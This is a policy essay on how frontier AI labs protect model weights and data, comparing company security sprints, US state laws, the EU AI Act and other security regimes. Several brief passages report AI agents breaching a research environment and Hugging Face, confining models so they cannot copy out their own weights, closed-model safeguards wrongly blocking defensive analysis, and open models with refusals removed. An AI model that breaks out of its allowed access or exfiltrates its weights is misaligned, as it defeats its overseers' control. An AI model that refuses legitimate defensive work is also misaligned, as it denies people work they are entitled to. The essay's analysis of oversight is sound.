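In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's new Mythos model was good enough to interest well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running autonomous agents at a scale the old access controls were not built for. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Teams could return to their normal jobs only after meeting strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

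Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. These measures are close to what RAND recommended in 2024. They also protect user logs, which most of the frameworks' security provisions barely cover. But the post gives no figures for the access that remained, so a reader can't tell whether ten people or several hundred could still reach the weights.

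The post also contains evidence against the claim that labs know their own systems best. Anthropic admitted that the April effort had overlooked test environments, especially those run by outside partners. It then paused its external cyber tests and asked every partner testing models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate the test machines, check the isolation before each test, state clearly what the model may attack, and monitor the model in real time. An inspector might also have missed these environments, but a standard list of places to check could have included them.

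OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) identifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, and it kept its largest run on hold until 28 August.

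The post is almost entirely about people who might misuse Astra and about the model acting without permission. In it, OpenAI mentioned neither staff training nor the theft of weights, although someone who stole the weights could run Astra without the safeguards the post describes. OpenAI's August measures for Astra did include stronger protection and encryption of the weights, Techzine reported. OpenAI's security commitments are spread across several announcements, none of which has the standing of its Preparedness Framework. eWeek asked in August whether the next version of the framework would make the emergency measures permanent.

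Much of OpenAI's other work used AI for defence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI's models were sorting almost all initial security alerts before analysts saw them. The models also searched the company's systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, while people remained responsible for high-impact decisions. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that mobilised more than 250 people across hundreds of systems. A rule written even two years earlier could hardly have required any of this, which supports the labs' point about speed.

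On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was preparing another "security sprint". Cathedral, an outside security firm, would work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Hale (2026) reported in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* that OpenAI also raised the rewards it pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

A sprint can fix many weaknesses quickly, but it ends, and general data-security law requires the programme to continue after the engineers return to their products. Anthropic's exit criteria only partly address this, since a team could meet them in June and let its access lists grow again by December. The November announcement also came after Reuters had asked OpenAI to comment on complaints about its security, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, which carried the Reuters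 report.

### When a promise becomes hard to keep

Critics of self-regulation say that a company that writes its own rules can relax them as soon as they become burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its promise about insider threats just before it took effect, and dropped its promise of security that could withstand state attackers as its models came closer to needing it. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

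Competition makes this more likely. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. It has also restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

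The sources were mostly anonymous, and people who complain about their employer may not be typical. But if they are right, OpenAI had the knowledge that the labs' argument relies on and was slow to act on it. In that case, an outside rule would have helped even if the people who wrote it knew much less about OpenAI's systems than the employees did.

Defenders of the frameworks reply that publication lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its policy, which it could do unseen if the policy were private. Anthropic posts old versions of its policy and a log of changes, so outsiders could see the new footnote on insiders. It has also reported its own lapses, such as finishing one round of model tests three days late, which it disclosed in October 2024.

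Investors have some power to hold companies to what they say about their security. After Russian hackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach its customers, shareholders sued and won a $26 million settlement. The US securities regulator also brought a fraud case. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of it but let the claim about a security statement on the company's website go ahead, though the regulator dropped the case the following year. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, so a false claim about their security could become expensive.

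A vague claim is much safer for developers. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and a shareholder would struggle to prove that the company lied about an ambition. Investors also care mostly about their own losses, and a share price reflects little of the harm that a stolen model might do to other people.

Customers also tend to overlook the theft of model weights. A hospital can refuse to buy from a lab that fails a SOC 2 audit, and can write security terms into its contract. It will ask about its patients' records, but it has little reason to ask whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights, because the product it pays for would still work after such a theft.

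Laws can make up for some of this. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. But the document a lab is legally required to follow may differ from the one the public knows. Anthropic calls version 3.4 of its policy voluntary and says it handles California's specific thresholds in separate compliance documents. Such a law can also punish a lab for breaking its commitments, but a lab that committed only to stopping criminals has not broken them if a government steals its weights.

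## The case for government standards and inspection

Supporters of government standards want a public authority to set the level of security labs must meet, inspect the labs and penalise those that fall short.

Supporters of government standards and inspection argue mainly that a lab bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose that a theft of weights would cost the lab $150 million and everyone else $1 billion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points is worth up to $3 million a year to the lab, but up to $23 million to society. If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, a well-run lab will turn it down.

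These figures are invented, and people disagree enormously about the harm to everyone else. But the argument doesn't depend on labs being careless or ignorant, so the fact that they know their own systems best doesn't refute it. A lab could understand its weaknesses perfectly and still leave some unfixed because fixing them would cost it more than it would save.

Mitch and colleagues warn that competition may lead a lab to spend less on security if it believes its rivals are doing the same. A rule that binds every lab removes that reason to cut back, as long as each lab trusts the authority to check the others. Anthropic dropped its promise of security against state attackers on the grounds that a careful company would lose too much by acting alone, which is a good argument for a common rule.

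Labs probably have every reason to guard secrets that a rival could use to take their customers, and the money and engineers to do it. Their incentive is weaker when the likely thief is a terrorist group or an intelligence service, which won't compete with them for sales. This limits the main argument against government standards and inspection, which is that labs are already motivated and able to protect their most valuable property.

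### What the law already requires

Four laws now set security duties specifically for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Main developers covered | Dates | Duty to protect weights | Staff security training | Report of a theft that injures nobody | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Describe its own practices and follow them | None | Not required | $1 million per violation |
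| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in the state | From 1 January 2027 | Describe its own practices and follow them | None in the framework duties | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Describe its own practices, follow them and pay for a yearly audit | None | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
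| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, or one that the European Commission designates | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | "Adequate" protection | On insider threats, under a voluntary code | Within five days, under the same code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from outsiders and from its own staff. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

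SB 53 requires disclosure and punishes a lab that misleads the public or breaks its own framework. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a lab that honestly described weak protection and kept to it would have met this part of the law. A lab may also redact details to protect its security or trade secrets.

SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. A lab has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, the lab doesn't have to report it until somebody has been hurt, and by then nobody could get the weights back.

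SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes thefts that damage property or cause its loss. That definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, though. Those employees can report a breach of the framework to the attorney general without retaliation. The lab must inform them of this right, and that notice is the closest SB 53 comes to a training duty.

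The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the framework duty covers, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but amendments signed in March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident, though a theft of weights still counts as one only if it causes death or injury.

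New York's choice of regulator may matter more than the wording of its act. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the Part 500 cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power under the act as broad and suggests that it may seek a leading role in AI, as it has in cybersecurity. The department could try to turn the act's disclosure duty into something closer to a standard, although a lab would probably challenge that in court.

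Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation that neither California nor New York has. Both of those states included third-party checks in earlier versions of their laws but dropped them before the final text.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the lab and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the lab from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the lab's internal controls and lists any material departures from the act. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

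This is real verification, but it is narrow. The auditor checks whether the lab has a framework that covers the required topics and follows it. A lab that promised SL2 and delivered it would pass. The act also requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier model safety, but doesn't mention expertise in preventing theft. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

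These laws may not last in their present form. A December 2025 presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House wants Congress to replace them with a light national framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found more agreement than this conflict suggests. Eight of the nine included security measures. CSIS found it surprising that the ninth, a model law proposed by Anthropic, did not.

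### The European standard

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to demanding a level of security. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the computing power the American states use as their threshold.

The word "adequate" leaves the required level of security nearly undefined, so the EU also has a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which labs can follow to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires a lab to state a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the lab should expect given what its models can do. This is roughly the range of attackers covered by RAND's SL3, though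 the goal can extend beyond it.

The code also lists safeguards, although a lab may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. For example, the lab must keep a register of every place where it stores weights, encrypt them, and review at least every six months who may reach them. Several of the measures deal with insiders:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might obtain, access to unreleased weights
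- training for staff in how to recognise and report insider threats
- confinement of the models themselves, so that they can't copy their own weights out
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

The code is therefore the only one of these instruments that calls for security training for lab staff. It also calls for more than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which doesn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders with access to the weights. The code doesn't specify which insiders a lab has to stop, so how much more it requires depends on the Commission's interpretation.

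A lab that follows the code must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has been injured.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the chapter with the security measures. Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy Article 55, but it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

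The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information the same month. A request can require a developer to hand over documents, and the Commission can fine a company that supplies misleading ones, but a request is not a finding that anyone has broken the law. The Commission can also order a developer to take corrective measures or withdraw a model from the market, but neither the act nor the code provides for routine visits by inspectors.

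### AI literacy and the White House accord

As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the AI Act required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures, as far as they could, to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". This is separate from a security duty, though the two are easy to confuse. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have replaced the literacy requirement with a request that governments encourage such measures.

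Under either wording, the article is about understanding AI. The act defines literacy as the skills and knowledge that let people use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their opportunities and risks. Literacy training might teach a personnel manager that a program for ranking job applicants can be biased. Security training would teach an engineer at a lab what to do when a friendly recruiter asks how the company stores its weights. A lab could give all its staff the first kind of training without offering the second.

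The US government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 it set up a scheme that lets companies give officials access to models before release. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a further agreement on 29 September between President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

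The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. Auditors also need a standard to check companies against. If each company writes its own controls, the accord has the same weakness as the Illinois audit and, unlike that audit, isn't backed by fines.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American regimes, which show what happens when one of the four elements a regime needs is weak.

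The first requirement is an overseer with enough authority and staff. For years NERC, an industry body, ran voluntary standards for the electricity grid, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005, after repeated blackouts, Congress gave it the power to impose penalties. HHS has had legal power over health data all along, but the number of its investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose.

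A regime also needs clear requirements, which can prescribe a measure, such as a fence, or an outcome, such as keeping intruders away from the chemicals. A university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building gains little from a fence around the whole campus, so an outcome requirement suits it better. But someone then has to judge whether the university's measures are good enough, which takes time and skill. Most of the regimes use both kinds of requirement.

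Verification is the third element. The Pentagon used to let contractors declare for themselves that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some did not use multi-factor authentication and some protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

The last element is enforcement, which the regimes use sparingly. A company that fails an inspection usually gets a plan and a deadline for fixing the problems, and it is fined or loses its licence only if it fails to fix them.

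California lets its attorney general fine labs but has no substantive security requirement and no routine check. Illinois takes a similar approach but adds a routine check. The EU has a loose security requirement and much larger fines, but it relies mainly on documents to find out what labs are doing.

Mitch and colleagues then describe four ways in which the US could govern AI security.

| Option | Who runs it | Labs covered | Likely security | Burden on labs |
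|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Department of Commerce, created by Congress | All that develop high-risk models | High, aimed at stopping state attackers | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | The programme that already approves cloud services for federal agencies | Those that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Those that join | Medium to low | Light |
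| Self-regulation with government help | No single body | Those that choose to cooperate | Low, with gains in particular areas | Lightest |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They admit that too little public data exists to show which regimes produce the best security, and they interviewed few current employees of AI labs. They don't name a best regime. In their view, the choice depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks the models are and how far one trusts the market.

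The government-enforced option is the most detailed version of what supporters want. A lab that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would register it and submit a security plan. The institute would review the plan against a set of required controls and broader outcomes, such as preventing sophisticated states from copying the weights. Together, the controls and outcomes would roughly match RAND's SL3 and SL4. Hackers from the National Security Agency or the civilian cybersecurity agency could then test whether the plan worked.

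The lab would report serious security incidents, including any theft of data, within 72 hours and summarize lesser ones every quarter. If it failed an inspection, it might have 30 days to fix a critical fault or 90 days to fix a moderate one. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. A lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue would reach that cap after about 11 weeks. The institute could also halt training or deployment until the lab had fixed the problem, and most labs would probably fear a halt more than the fine.

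The second option, authorisation for federal use, needs no new law from Congress. The White House could write the requirement into federal purchasing rules, and a lab that failed to meet it would lose its federal customers. The weakness is that if the requirements became expensive enough, a company with hundreds of millions of private users might give up the government's business.

### Reactors, pathogens and military secrets

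Three American regimes already combine staff training, vetting and inspection to protect things that a thief could use to kill people, so they are the obvious models for stricter regulation of AI labs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and can suspend or revoke a licence. It bases its security requirements on the design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. These include hackers and a well-trained armed group that may have an insider's help. Under the rules in force in 2025, anyone who entered the protected areas without an escort had to pass a background check and a psychological assessment. Staff learned to notice and report worrying behaviour in colleagues, with a refresher every year. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at each plant, and at least every three years it stages a mock attack against the guards.

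The nuclear rules closely resemble RAND's approach of naming the attacker first and then testing the defence. But they don't require a plant's owner to defend it against an attack by a foreign government, because national defence is the state's job. That exception fits AI labs poorly, because foreign governments are the attackers that worry the experts most.

The exception may still be a useful guide to dividing the work. The law could make a lab responsible for stopping criminals and ordinary insiders, and make the government share responsibility for stopping stronger attackers. But while soldiers can guard the approaches to a reactor, a spy may reach a lab's computers through a foreign supplier or an employee's home. The government would have to work inside the lab's own systems to do its share.

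Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with one of two federal departments and accept inspections, some of them unannounced. The FBI must check each person before the laboratory gives them access, and approval lasts at most three years. The laboratory must train people in safety, security and emergency procedures before they start and again every year. Those who work with the highest-risk pathogens and toxins also get a yearly briefing on insider threats.

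These rules fit AI labs better in some respects, because they govern researchers who publish, move between institutions and often come from abroad. They also sensibly require a laboratory that finds a vial missing to report it immediately, even if the vial later turns up and nobody has fallen ill. SB 53 would be much stronger if it applied the same rule to model weights.

An inspector can detect the theft of a vial by counting the vials in a freezer, but counting a lab's copies of a model would not detect the theft of its weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Inspections of AI labs would have to concentrate on access records and outgoing data, which are harder to check than an inventory.

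Companies that handle the government's classified information follow the strictest personnel rules. The government vets their employees. Each employee must receive a security briefing and training on insider threats before seeing any classified information, and must repeat both every year. Staff must report suspicious approaches and many of their foreign contacts. The company must limit the influence of foreign owners, and it can lose its permission to hold classified material. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that these detailed rules were easier to follow than vaguer ones, although other interviewees found prescriptive standards too rigid.

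The government can demand all this because it owns the secrets and the company chose to take the contract. An AI lab makes its own weights, and it may have no federal contracts to lose. Security clearances are also normally open only to US citizens, while labs employ many researchers who aren't. A rule that copied the clearance system would force a lab to take some of its best people off its most important work.

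Illinois has adopted a small part of this regime. From January 2027, a privately held lab must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it. This gives officials information about foreign influence, but the act doesn't let them limit that influence by objecting to an owner.

Another weakness of all three analogies is that, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, there is little precedent to show how a security failure at an AI company would cause serious harm to society. Engineers, by contrast, have decades of experience with reactors and know fairly well what a release of radiation does. Someone who thinks a security failure at a lab is unlikely to cause serious harm will see no reason to treat the lab like a nuclear plant.

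### Can rules and inspectors keep up?

Good evidence supports the labs' complaint that rules lag behind threats. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Some companies said the guidance was no longer very relevant to them. The plants' standards described outcomes, which are supposed to age well, but the regulator still has to keep its guidance on what those standards mean up to date.

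Government security rules can also lapse or change. Congress let the chemical programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its nuclear rules, including those on security, to reduce unnecessary burdens.

Regulators can move faster when the law lets them issue orders directly. In February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their security without first going through its usual rulemaking process. An AI regulator with a similar power could order every lab to isolate its test environments within weeks of the first escape, and use the slower process to set the general standard.

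Legislators can also require regular reviews. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies SB 53 covers. Illinois's act calls for a yearly report from the state's emergency management agency with any changes the agency would make to the act. But the legislatures can ignore these recommendations.

The objection that governments lack expertise is harder to answer. Most of the people who best understand how to protect weights work for the labs or for intelligence agencies, and a state government can't match a lab's salaries. The agencies that receive incident reports in California and Illinois specialise in emergencies such as floods and wildfires. New York's financial regulator has almost a decade of experience with cybersecurity at banks and insurers, but not at AI labs.

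The small number of AI labs would make them much easier to inspect. HHS is responsible for more than a million health care organisations, so 60 investigators could visit only a tiny share of them. An AI regulator with 60 inspectors and ten labs could keep six people at each lab, long enough to learn how the systems work. The labs could pay for the inspectors. Illinois will charge each large developer its share of the cost of running the state's act, and New York has a similar charge, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

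An inspector also doesn't need to know a lab's systems better than its engineers do. She can ask for the list of people who can read the weights, pick 20 names and find out why each needs access. She can also ask which systems the last security review left out. Anthropic's, for example, left out its test environments. Judging whether a lab could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and a regulator would have to borrow people from the agencies that carry out such attacks.

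Inspection creates its own risk, because a regulator that collects every lab's security plans becomes an attractive target. Illinois partly addresses this by letting a lab require its auditor to read documents on site, without copying or removing them. A national regulator could do the same and keep its most sensitive findings at the labs. It would then have to protect its inspectors from bribery and blackmail, since each would know where several labs were weakest.

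## The case against strict security

Critics of strict security mostly accept that a foreign intelligence service could steal a lab's weights. They argue that the measures needed to stop it would slow research, drive away good staff, shut out smaller companies and concentrate power, and that these effects would do more harm than the thefts.

Few critics of strict security oppose every duty. Someone who thinks shielded rooms waste money can still want labs to close old accounts and encrypt chat logs. The broadest objection comes from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, which argues that rigid rules are unlikely to be effective when technology changes so fast. It prefers shaping market incentives so that companies bear the costs of their own poor security.

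That objection applies to fixed rules at any level, but it is weaker against general data-security law, which mostly requires a company to keep reassessing its own risks. Incentives also need some kind of standard, because before a court can make a lab pay for a theft that harmed other people, it has to decide what the lab should have done to prevent it.

### Research in compartments

Much of the evidence that strict security slows research comes from people who design it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their top two levels of protection for know-how to disrupt daily work, and they add that some of the measures may be impossible without government help. They don't judge whether the protection is worth the disruption.

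Suppose an engineer notices that a training run keeps failing and suspects the cause is how another team filtered the data. Today she can ask them over lunch. In a lab that strictly limits what teams can share with each other, she would need permission to learn how the filter works, and she might not know which team to ask.

Safety research could suffer too. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal workings produce its answers, so they need direct access to the weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts this work inside the sealed enclaves, where untested code is banned. A researcher who now tries 20 small variations in an afternoon might have to wait for approval of each one. An academic visitor would need a constant escort.

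A lab could reduce the delay by approving a flexible set of research tools in advance, or by letting safety researchers study older models outside the enclaves. But a dangerous behaviour may appear first in the newest model, which has the strictest protection.

Secrecy can also hide dangers from the people closest to them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant didn't know that storing too much material in one place could start a chain reaction, because the army had kept the physics from them. The plant's engineers could fix the problem only after the army let Feynman explain it.

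Strict compartments could keep employees from reporting wrongdoing by limiting what each of them knows. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting to a different barrier, broad confidentiality agreements, which they said stopped them from warning the public about risks. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July 2026 letter in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Employees who had seen only a small part of their company's work would have found it harder to judge whether such a request was necessary.

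Legal protection for whistleblowers partly answers this objection. The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues describe includes it, and California already protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks. A lab can also share more information with a cross-section of its staff, as Anthropic does by showing its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Neither measure fully replaces casual contact between teams, so the objection is still a good one against strict compartments for know-how. It is a weak objection to limits on who can copy the weights, because most researchers can use a model without being able to copy it.

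### Foreign-born staff

If everyone must report foreign contacts and travel, the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. An engineer whose family lives in Ohio may have nothing to report, while a colleague from Hangzhou may have to list her parents, her school friends and every trip home. Investigators who rely on American records will also know less about her, which could count against her even if she has done nothing wrong.

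The US government has already faced similar complaints. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of espionage and research-fraud prosecutions. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said the programme had contributed to a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

Labs would find it hard to manage without foreign staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October 2026. The report gives no percentages, but a study by MacroPolo, a think tank, offers a rough guide. It covered researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in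 China and 37% in the United States. These figures include university researchers, and some people with Chinese degrees may since have become American citizens.

Federal law limits how far a lab can act on nationality. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin in hiring, promotion or working conditions. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject or dismiss people because of their citizenship status. The citizenship protection covers citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green-card holders, but not people on temporary work visas.

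Both laws make exceptions for security rules set by the government. A lab may hire only citizens for a job if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII also lets an employer turn away someone who fails a security requirement set under a federal statute or executive order. A lab's own policy doesn't qualify for either exception.

A private screening system modelled on government clearances can create legal problems. The NIST catalogue text in the SL5 draft lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria for screening outside developers. A lab that applied those criteria without being legally required to could break the law. It is safer to ask everyone the same questions and judge each person's answers, although a rule that in practice excludes mostly one national group may still lead to a lawsuit.

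Export law can require a lab to consider nationality. US regulations treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology or source code as an export to that person's country, even if the employer and the employee are both in San Francisco. The employer may need a licence for this "deemed export". Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't normally count as foreign for this purpose, so a company that hires only citizens to comply with export rules usually goes further than the rules require. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

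On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned other companies that the controls could also cover indirect access, for example if a foreign employee's coding tool automatically sent her work to one of the models. Commerce withdrew the controls, including those on deemed exports, on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on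 Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Nationality is a crude test of whether an employee is a security risk. Several Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. Foreign governments can put pressure on people through relatives at home. But a citizens-only rule would not have stopped Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who had worked at Twitter and sold private information about Saudi Arabia's critics. A jury convicted him in 2022 of spying for the kingdom.

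Many safeguards don't depend on where an employee comes from. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data protect the weights from any single employee. OpenAI trains staff to wipe whiteboards, keep the company logo out of sight outside the office and be wary of a friendly stranger at a playground who asks about their work. These precautions may be tiresome, but they apply to everybody. The discrimination argument therefore applies mainly to the intrusive vetting at the top levels, and is no reason to drop general training or access controls.

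### The cost to smaller companies

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and make the United States less competitive. Small firms suffer most because many security costs are fixed. A shielded building costs about the same for a company with $500 million in annual revenue as for one with $20 billion. If SL4 cost a hypothetical $200 million a year, it would take 40% of the smaller company's revenue and 1% of the larger one's.

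Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost a lab. Mitch and colleagues rate the burden of each regime only as high, medium or low. The lack of cost figures equally weakens the critics' claim that the top levels cost more than their protection is worth and any claim that they are worth the money.

A lab that had to wait for shielded rooms or redesigned chips would lose money from the delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or about $1.4 million for each day of delay. The estimate was made to show the value of getting data centres running quickly and doesn't cover security, but the losses from a security delay would be similar in kind.

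Security can also interrupt a data centre after it opens. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, notes that containing an intruder can mean losing expensive computing time. It adds that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not handle the volume of data that AI systems move. A lab might need to build new tools, which would again be easier for a large company.

Ordinary duties are much cheaper. HHS's estimate for its proposed HIPAA changes works out to an average of less than $9,000 per regulated organisation in the first year. A hospital would pay far more than a dentist, but similar duties would probably cost an AI lab little compared with a training run.

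Legislators can also exempt small companies, as California, New York and Illinois do by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That works as long as small companies have less dangerous models. If a small company trained a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the theft of that model would be just as dangerous as if a large company had trained it. Renting space in a shared secure data centre might help the small company meet a high standard without paying for a whole building, although a site holding several labs' weights would be a more tempting target.

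### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download, study and modify them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others responded on 24 July with an open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. By the time Anthropic replied three days later, 77 organisations had signed, according to PPC Land. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the letter's text.

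The letter argues that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models that they can run and adapt themselves. Many researchers can look for flaws in a published model, whereas closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories also argue that open weights create competition, and that relying on a few closed models gives a few companies control of critical technology.

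Safeguards on closed models can block defensive security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports.

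A lab can give defenders access without publishing its weights. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, lets vetted organisations use its cyber models to find and fix flaws. But that access then depends on decisions by the lab and the government. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested in June that the export order on Fable had taken the best models away from defenders.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open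 or closed.

Developers also lose control of the safeguards on a published model. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that someone has made a version of every open-weight model with the refusals removed. Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the usual name for such versions. The letter concedes that a developer can't easily trace or reverse changes to weights it has released.

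Commercial interests complicate the debate. Venture capitalist Bill Gurley wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. Nvidia, one of the first signatories, sells chips to the people who run open models. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the AI companies defending continued access to Chinese models were sincere.

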